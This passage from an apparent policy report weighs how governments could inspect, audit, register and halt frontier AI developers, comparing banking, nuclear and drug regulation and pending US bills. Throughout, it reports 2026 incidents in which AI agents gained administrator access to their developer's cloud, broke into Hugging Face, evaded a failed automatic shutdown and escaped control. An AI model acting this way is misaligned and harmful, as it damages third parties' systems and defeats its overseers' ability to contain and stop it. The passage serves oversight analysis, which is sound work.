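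OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the company's pilot program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR reported in October that outside testing had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Outside testing is useful, but OpenAI can decide whom to invite and when to stop.

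### The laws that already reach inside

Companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors about important events. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, they must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud systems in July. A listed company might have had to disclose that, but OpenAI was still private. Because the rule is about money for investors, it can also miss an incident that costs them little but reveals a serious danger. For example, a model that sends one question to a chatbot probably wouldn't count as material.

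Whistleblower laws can get information out sooner, since employees often know about a problem long before investors do. But most of these laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and a reckless experiment may be legal. SB 53 helps by protecting certain safety employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The employee still needs to reach someone who understands the warning and has the authority to act on it.

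Workplace safety inspectors can enter an office or factory, and federal law requires employers to remove recognized hazards that could kill or seriously injure employees. This would cover a laboratory where a robot might crush a technician. It doesn't cover an AI agent that attacks a stranger's computers, because the law protects employees, not the public. Federal inspectors also need a court order to stop a dangerous activity if the employer won't.

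Directors have a duty to pay attention to the main dangers of their business. In 2015 three people died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell, a Texas company. A shareholder sued the directors, and in 2019 Delaware's supreme court let the case proceed because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI company's directors could face a similar suit if they ignored reports of escaping agents. But directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, such claims are very hard to prove, and OpenAI's board already has a safety committee.

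OpenAI's unusual structure gives the attorneys general of Delaware and California more influence over it, because they oversee charities and a nonprofit foundation controls the company. When OpenAI reorganized in 2025, it agreed with them that the foundation's safety committee could halt the release of a model and that directors would put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits when deciding safety questions. Those commitments give someone outside the company a way to hold OpenAI to its promises. But they don't apply to its competitors, and attorneys general have few employees who could judge whether a training run is safe.

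Export controls can work much faster. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreigners. The department can restrict who receives a model or its weights. But a developer exports nothing if it keeps a model in one building and lets only American employees use it, even if they run dangerous experiments with it.

### What bank and nuclear inspectors can do

Governments already supervise some companies from the inside because a failure could hurt people who never dealt with them.

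| | Bank examiners | Nuclear inspectors | Outsiders at an American AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they enter? | Yes, and some work permanently at the largest banks | Yes, and they work full time at every power plant | Usually only by invitation |
| Must the company tell them about trouble? | Yes, within 36 hours for a serious computer incident | Yes, within an hour of declaring an emergency | Only some incidents, under state or foreign law |
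| Can they order a halt? | Yes, temporarily, though the bank can go to court | Yes, their agency can shut down a plant | No agency has a general power to halt training |

In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Nobody had been hurt, and the commission didn't need to prove that an accident was about to happen. No American agency has a comparable power to halt an AI training run because the staff monitoring it are negligent.

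Mehta borrows a different tool from banking. Banks with riskier loans must hold more of their own money to absorb losses, and Mehta would similarly require stronger safeguards for riskier internal models. One of his measures multiplies three numbers:

*risk = C × A × R*

*C* is the computation used to train the model, *A* is how independently it can act, and *R* is how many systems and people it can affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, and the model's score is the product of all three. A model with a *C* of 100 and an *A* of 0.8 scores 0.8 if its developer has almost sealed it off, with an *R* of 0.01. It scores 40 if it can reach half as many systems and people as the most widely used model, with an *R* of 0.5.

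The weakness is that a developer may be wrong about how well it has sealed off the model, as OpenAI was on September 20. Mehta therefore sets a minimum *R* for very capable models. With a minimum of 0.1, the sealed-off model would score 8. These numbers are also much rougher than a bank's, which are based on long records of loan defaults.

Supervision also fails in industries that have had it for decades. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings on file. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, although federal inspectors had worked there the whole time. A right to enter is of little use if inspectors look in the wrong place or don't act on what they find.

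### Would companies keep control anyway?

Skeptics reply that developers have strong commercial reasons to control their models. An escaped agent can damage the company's computers, leak its secrets and frighten its customers. OpenAI's behavior partly supports this argument. It stopped training twice without an order from any regulator and shelved a model it could have sold. It also added monitoring that, by its own August estimate, took about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

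But OpenAI acted after its agents had hacked other people. Before July, it hadn't applied its monitoring to all training runs in which models used tools. Companies have weaker commercial reasons for caution when strangers bear the losses, and a cautious company can lose its lead. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its pause hurt it competitively.

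Anthropic decided in August that it didn't need to slow down and pointed to a 186-page report on its risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It may well have been right, but the public had to weigh its confidence against another company's caution, and no American regulator had the job of checking either. The companies can't easily solve this by agreeing to slow down together, because competitors who make such agreements risk violating antitrust law. TechSpot reports that public support for a slowdown from the heads of both companies has already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. A regulator's rule would bind all the companies without requiring a private agreement between them.

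The skeptics also object that inspectors wouldn't understand what they were looking at. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide. This is a serious problem for judging whether a model is deceptive, since even its developer may not know.

Checking basic precautions takes less technical expertise. An inspector wouldn't have needed to understand OpenAI's research model to ask for a demonstration of the automatic shutdown that failed on September 20. Inspectors could also check whether alarms reach someone who is awake, whether the company monitors every training run and whether it has fixed the faults they found last time. OpenAI itself now favors some compulsory checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September,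 calls for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run using rewards continues. These documents would give inspectors something definite to test, but someone outside the company should also judge them.

### How much new authority do these risks justify?

Negligence law is enough to compensate people physically injured by an unreleased model, as long as they can find out what happened, so developers should have to promptly tell the owners of any system their agents break into. They should also have to meet a security standard for the weights of their most capable models. Existing cybersecurity agencies could enforce both rules if legislators gave them the authority.

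Loss of control and automated AI research need more than that. Someone outside the company should be able to enter, see the results of internal tests and order a halt, and no American agency now has all three powers. Both risks therefore belong on the fourth step of the scale, because the supervision would be new even if an existing agency took it on.

The events of 2026 support a right to inspect more strongly than a broad power to halt. OpenAI eventually stopped its models, but no public authority could confirm that it was safe to restart them. A halt order should therefore require evidence of a specific failure, such as a shutdown system that doesn't work, and should expire within days unless a judge extends it. The June order against Anthropic ended up cutting off every customer, which is a good reason for those limits.

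## Which new mechanisms have been built or proposed, and what do they add?

American legislators have mostly required AI companies to disclose information, rather than letting officials inspect them or halt their work. Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that make the largest developers explain how they manage severe risks and report serious incidents. Stronger proposals range from registering models to approving them before release.

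### Published plans and incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It addresses *catastrophic risk*, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test for such risks, protect unreleased weights and manage their own use of their models. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

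SB 53 also gives the state some information about internal deployment. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The law doesn't let the office enter the company to check.

Most of the final amendments to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act brought it into line with California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). One difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois passed its own version, SB 315, in July 2026.

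The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when it came out, but the act still applies to Meta.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
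| Training computation that triggers duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

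Governments lacked evidence to base rules on. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out that rules written too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed. They support requiring developers to disclose what they know first, so that later rules can draw on that information. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.) In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the free-market American Enterprise Institute also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

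It is too early to say how well the reports work. California will publish its first annual summary of incidents, without company names, in 2027. Aviation's experience with reporting is somewhat encouraging. Since 1976, American pilots have sent confidential accounts of their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and looks for patterns. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize pilots for honest mistakes they report promptly, so investigators hear about many dangers that haven't yet caused a crash.

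SB 53 would leave out most near misses, because it rarely counts an incident in which nobody is hurt. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks narrowing it was a mistake. The European code is broader, because its list of serious incidents includes cyberattacks and models that copy their own weights to outside computers.

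The main objection to published frameworks is that each company writes its own promises, so a developer can promise little and have little to violate. It can also weaken its framework as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. California's $1 million penalty is tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue, which reached that amount about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The maximum European fine would be about $2 billion if Anthropic's revenue stayed at that rate for a full year.

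Defenders can reply that a public promise is useful even if the fine for breaking it is small. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a family suing a developer could use the framework to show which precautions the company thought necessary. But outsiders need a way to learn that a company has broken its promise, and SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers covers only certain safety employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed this protection. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

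In September 2026, after several incidents with rogue AI agents, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his office released its next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

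### Independent audits

SB 53 once included audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Illinois became the first state to require them. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier safety every year to check whether it has complied with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer must send the report to the state and publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

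An audit lets the state check a company's account without employing the experts itself. But the Illinois auditor checks compliance, not whether a model is safe, so a developer that follows a weak framework will pass. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, though hardly any exist for frontier AI.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, a familiar weakness. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. Economists led by Esther Duflo ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid the auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Illinois could copy this fairly easily, because the law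 already lets the state charge large developers fees to cover its costs. The state could assign the auditors itself and add their pay to the fees.

Even an honest auditor with good access may not reach a clear answer. In METR's study of Anthropic's research, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR reported that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Audits are therefore more reliable for checking, for example, whether a shutdown system works than for judging how close a company is to automating its research.

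### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence," the administration's term for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

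The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting for an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

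A company could hire an auditor on December 31, give it a narrow task and still meet that deadline. The published dates don't specify which standard the auditor applies or who reads the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. It is a good question, though her firm sells AI audits and she has an interest in the answer. Congress faced the same question after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts, and in 2002 it created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

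In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. A team including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford later scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. The average score was 53 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting model weights, though companies have good reasons not to disclose their security measures.

The best argument for a voluntary accord is speed. If the companies meet the deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. The accord also has some legal force, because the FTC can act against a company that falsely tells customers it has kept its promise. But a company that openly abandons its promise isn't deceiving anyone, so although the accord is a useful trial of auditing, it is a poor substitute for a legal requirement.

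### A register of models

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of frontier models, so that the government knows which models exist and can ask companies about them. Before deploying a frontier model, its developer would confidentially tell the government how big the model is, what data and how much computation went into it, how it was tested, and what risks the developer knows of. The model would not have to pass any test.

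Governments already register cars, pesticides and companies, and China registers algorithms and chatbots. The United States briefly had something similar. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers tell the government when they trained very large models and share the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Hadfield's version adds a way to enforce the duty. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring someone without permission to work. If one developer discovered a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, officials could suspend a registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. Foreign developers would also need to register if they wanted American business customers.

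This switch works best on models that customers reach over the internet. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep running it, and criminals won't check whether it is registered. Hadfield's register would also miss models that a company uses only internally, unless legislatures required registration when training begins. The register would still contain only what developers know and disclose, but officials would learn which questions to ask, and Hadfield expects it to help build the expertise that agencies now lack.

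### A register of agents

Registration would serve a different purpose for AI agents, which is to provide a name and address for lawsuits. Hadfield borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who suggested testing an agent by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million selling goods online. Such an agent might hire people and sign contracts with suppliers, who would need those details to sue if it failed to pay.

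Companies solve this problem by naming someone to receive legal papers in each state where they do business. Hadfield would similarly link each AI agent to a person or company responsible for it. She thinks the law may eventually let AI agents own property and be sued directly, as corporations can. In that case, the agents would also need assets or insurance to pay claims.

A fraudster could avoid registering an agent, or register it to a shell company with no money. To prevent this, Hadfield proposes requiring businesses to check the registration of any agent they deal with, and letting officials revoke it. That should work for an agent that needs to open a bank account or sign a lease. It would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they didn't need a contract with the company to do so. A register of agents is therefore mostly a commercial tool, and existing business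 registries could run it.

### Private regulators with a license

Hadfield's most ambitious proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is a *regulatory market*. The government would set a goal, such as that a model must not help terrorists develop a biological weapon more than other tools do. It would then license several private regulators to work out how to meet that goal. Each AI developer would have to hire one of them and follow its rules, and the government would check whether the regulators were achieving the goal.

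Competing private regulators are meant to bring in expertise and money that governments lack. They could raise capital, pay competitive salaries and profit from inventing better tests. American stockbrokers already answer to a private regulator, FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises, but FINRA has no competitors.

Competition could also produce lenient regulators, since developers will prefer one that requires less. Hadfield replies that a private regulator loses its whole business if the government revokes its license, which the government can realistically do because developers could switch to another regulator. She claims only that capture is probably no more likely than with a public agency.

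European medical device regulation shows how private certification can fail. Manufacturers there choose among competing private bodies that governments authorize to certify their products. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality controls of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. The EU responded with unannounced inspections and closer supervision of the certifiers.

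Regulatory markets also require the government to notice when a private regulator is failing. For self-driving cars, it can count crashes. But if a type of disaster has never happened, a careless regulator and an excellent one will have the same record. Regulatory markets are therefore more promising for frequent, measurable harms than for loss of control.

### Approval before release

The strongest proposal would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare this to the approval of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development.

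Approval requirements have prevented disasters in medicine. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in countries that had allowed it. Kelsey knew what evidence to ask for, but no comparable test can show that a general-purpose AI model is safe, so officials might block useful models or approve dangerous ones. An approval law could reduce this problem by starting with narrow grounds for refusal, such as a missing test or a shutdown system that doesn't work.

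Such a law would also have to comply with the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, an order that blocks speech in advance. The closest precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who as a graduate student in the 1990s wanted to publish an encryption program without the government license that export rules required. A federal judge ruled that his source code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case but never issued a new decision, so the question remains open.

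Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model, which researchers can read and discuss, and what people write with a model's help, but probably not the model's weights. They still expect courts to accept an approval system if it has proper procedures, such as the quick decision and prompt review by a judge that the Supreme Court has required in film censorship cases.

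Making AI research secret would be much harder to defend. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, and a general fear of misaligned AI might not be enough.

Mark and Scher consider administrative law a bigger obstacle to approval than free speech. Courts now expect Congress to clearly authorize any major new regulatory program, so an agency can't base one on an old statute. Ordinary rulemaking may also take so long that developers release several generations of models before it finishes. Congress would therefore have to give the regulator both the power to refuse approval and a faster procedure.

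### Models that the thresholds miss

Each of these measures needs a test for which developers and models it covers. The American laws set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation. California's law counts the original training and any later fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards. A developer therefore can't get below the threshold by leaving the later stages out of the count.

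A model may not need 10²⁶ operations of training compute to advance the frontier. Kaplan reported on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, says that these models include some that advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figures include the later stages of training.

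Anthropic hasn't said which of its models fall below SB 53's compute threshold. If it has trained even one model above the threshold, it counts as a frontier developer in California, but the duties to publish a framework, summarize risks and report incidents apply only to the models above it. If a smaller Claude model escaped and killed someone, SB 53 would encourage but not require Anthropic to report it. The whistleblower rules, however, cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, so their rules would exclude the same models.

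The European law misses fewer capable models than the American threshold does. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate smaller models that are just as capable, but only after someone notices them.

Critics of California's vetoed 2024 bill warned that a fixed threshold could miss models trained more efficiently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them.

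Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on November 30 that the threshold is about a hundredth of the computation used for leading models and would burden smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Anthropic's figures, published four days later, weaken his claim about leading models. A revenue test can address much of the concern about smaller companies, and SB 53's main duties already apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

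A lower computation threshold would help for a while. If the computation needed to reach the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. If it fell by five-sixths each year, the same drop would take about 15 months. Outsiders also have trouble checking how much computation a model used, because companies usually keep that secret. McCandlish said people had generally overestimated how much Anthropic used.

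Legislators could instead use a model's abilities as the trigger, and McCandlish suggests they should do so in part. Abilities are closer to what legislators care about, but a developer needs to know its duties before training starts, and nobody knows a model's abilities until at least some of the training is done.

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed another trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate a company, rather than each of its models, if the company met a condition such as spending more than a set amount on AI research and development. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's overall management as well as its individual loans.

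This trigger suits risks that arise inside companies. A developer's security, monitoring and treatment of whistleblowers affect all its models, including those it never releases. The developer would also know in advance that the law applied, and it couldn't escape its duties by training models more efficiently.

Existing laws already base their coverage partly on a company's revenue, but revenue is a poor guide to danger inside a laboratory. The startup Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion in 2025 with no product to sell. A company like that could train a very powerful model and still fall below the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53. The law gives smaller frontier developers some duties, such as reporting incidents, but provides penalties only for large ones. A test based on research spending would be more likely to cover such a startup.

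A spending test could also cover a retailer that spends heavily on software for recommending products, so the law should count only spending on general-purpose models. It should also combine the spending of related companies, as California's revenue test combines their revenue, because a developer could otherwise stay under the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries.

The harder objection to a spending test is that it would miss a small team that builds something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by modifying a model that someone else has published. A legislature could use spending to decide which companies have continuing duties, and also let a regulator designate any other developer whose model reaches a dangerous level of ability, as the European Commission can. The regulator would probably learn about some of those developers late, but it could then act without waiting for a new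 statute.

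## Should new powers go to existing regulators or to a new AI body?

A legislature that wants officials to inspect AI companies and halt dangerous work must decide whether to give those powers to an existing agency or a new one. Governments have done both with other technologies.

### How other technologies got their regulators

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company hadn't tested the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died. The FDA already existed, but the law of the time mainly let it act against false labels. It could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir," which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and it gave the FDA the job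 of reviewing that evidence rather than creating a new agency.

In aviation, Congress chose a new agency over the existing regulator. The Commerce Department had licensed pilots and certified aircraft since 1926, but civilian and military authorities each managed their own traffic in the same airspace. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and in 1958 military jets hit two more airliners. Congress responded that year by creating a separate Federal Aviation Agency to control both kinds of traffic.

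Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission so that civilians could take over a secret weapons program from the Army, not in response to an accident. At first there was no private nuclear industry to regulate.

The United States never created a regulator for computers, although software errors have contributed to deaths. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, partly because of programming errors, and at least three died. The FDA handled the case because the machine was a medical device. Aviation officials likewise check the software in aircraft, and bank examiners check the software in banks. The main exception was personal data, for which Sweden created a data inspection board in 1973 and required organizations to get permits for computerized files about people. The US Senate considered a privacy board a year later, but Congress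 created only a temporary study commission.

A visible disaster often leads to a new law but doesn't settle who enforces it. A separate body seems more likely when the work needs specialists no agency employs, or when the danger spans several agencies' responsibilities, as air traffic did. Both conditions apply to supervising frontier AI developers.

These few cases can't prove much, however. People remember them because they were dramatic, and each had its own causes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, and Congress still created no software regulator. The cases also show only when politicians create agencies, not whether a new agency works better than an enlarged old one.

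### How far the FTC can stretch

The FTC is making the most ambitious current attempt to govern AI through an existing agency. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On October 14 it sent them subpoenas called *civil investigative demands*, as Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). These details come from one unnamed person familiar with the inquiry, who also said the FTC would send demands to outside AI organizations and make top executives testify. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives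 later in October, Axios reported.

The FTC is relying on its power over "unfair or deceptive" practices, which Congress gave it in 1938. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If a developer advertised strong safeguards while knowing they were failing, the FTC would have a good case for deception. An escape during training is harder to fit into either category, because the victim may be another company and the developer may have made no promises to its customers about escapes.

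The FTC has interpreted these words broadly before. After hackers stole customers' data from the Wyndham hotel chain, an appeals court agreed in 2015 that careless data security could be an unfair practice. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out an order telling LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonable" security program, because the order didn't say exactly what the company had to do. An order to keep AI models "reasonably contained" could fail for the same reason.

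The FTC also can't fine a company for most first offenses of this kind. It usually has to obtain an order and wait for the company to break it, as when Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. It can't license models, station inspectors in a laboratory or stop a training run by itself. To halt a run quickly, it would have to persuade a federal judge that the developer was violating consumer law or was about to. The inquiry may reveal a lot about past incidents, but the FTC would be a poor choice to supervise future training runs unless Congress gave it quite different powers.

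### Old statutes after Chevron

An agency might try to close these gaps by reading its old law more broadly. That became riskier in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright*. Under that doctrine, federal judges had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if they would have read the statute differently.

*Loper Bright* concerned a federal law that let fisheries officials put observers on herring boats but didn't say who would pay for them. The officials decided that the boats' owners would, at up to $710 a day. Under *Chevron*, the officials' reading of the law only had to be reasonable. After *Loper Bright*, judges must find the best reading themselves, though an agency's expertise may still persuade them.

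If the FTC wrote a rule declaring it unfair to train a frontier model without a working shutdown system, the agency would keep some discretion, because Congress has expressly told it to define unfair practices. But a judge would decide independently whether a danger to strangers' computers counts as an injury to consumers. The FTC's procedures for such rules are also slow and easy to get wrong. In 2025 an appeals court struck down its rule on canceling subscriptions because the agency had skipped a required analysis of costs and benefits.

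The end of *Chevron* is a reason for Congress to write a clear AI statute, but it doesn't favor a new agency over an old one, since courts would review a vague mandate the same way for both. Congress can still leave technical details to either. For example, it could tell a regulator to set "appropriate" containment standards and update them every year. A court would then mainly check that the regulator had stayed within the limits Congress set and given good reasons.

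### Britain's experts and Europe's enforcers

Britain leaves enforcement to existing regulators. In a 2023 policy paper, the government asked the bodies that oversee medicines, communications, personal data and finance to apply five common principles under the laws they already had. The AI Security Institute, founded that year as the AI Safety Institute, supplies technical knowledge and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It tests frontier models only with the developers' agreement and can't order developers to change anything.

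The data regulator has already handled AI cases under this arrangement. In 2023 it warned Snap, the owner of Snapchat, that the company might not have properly assessed the risks of its chatbot to children. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the regulator closed the case the next year without a fine. The regulator had more difficulty with Clearview AI, which it fined £7.5 million in 2022. The company argued that British data law didn't cover its work for foreign police forces, and a tribunal didn't settle that point in the regulator's favor until October 2025. Neither case required the regulator to judge whether a developer could control its model. The institute has people who could judge that, but it has no power to act on their findings.

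The European Union gave legal powers over general-purpose models to a new body, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and have a model withdrawn from the European market. Four months is too short to judge its enforcement. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but some of them promote AI research and investment, so the office has a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting and regulating a technology. Existing national authorities police many other uses of AI, but many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them.

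Britain's experts therefore lack legal powers, while the EU has those powers but only a modest staff to cover several jobs. A better design would combine a technical team like Britain's with legal authority like the EU's.

### Three bills and one department

All three leading proposals in Congress would put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. The department already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with developers. Even before the incidents of 2026, a U.S. Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, proposed creating an office in the department during the Congress that ended in January 2025.

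Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the current proposals, none of which is law.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a House Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Senate Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, House Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a House Republican |
| Who assesses the models or their developers | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
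| What the government could block | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | The release of any advanced model it hasn't approved | Models that look unacceptably dangerous, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required before release | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July, and Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised it. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go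 to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

These are good protections against an arbitrary official, but the test of "imminent" catastrophe is narrow. An inspector might find a broken shutdown system months before anyone could show that a disaster was near. The July bill would also have made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have reduced conflicts between agencies but left no alternative if the secretary refused to act.

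The MONITOR Act would require approval for every release it covers, so the government wouldn't need to prove an emergency first. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. But approval at release comes too late to prevent an accident during training.

Of the proposals, the SAFE AI Act would most closely regulate what happens inside AI companies, because evaluators would test models before employees started using them. CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research and limit how fast a developer's models improve. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, so if it passed in July 2027, the main duties would begin in January 2029, but the secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately.

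### What happens to state law

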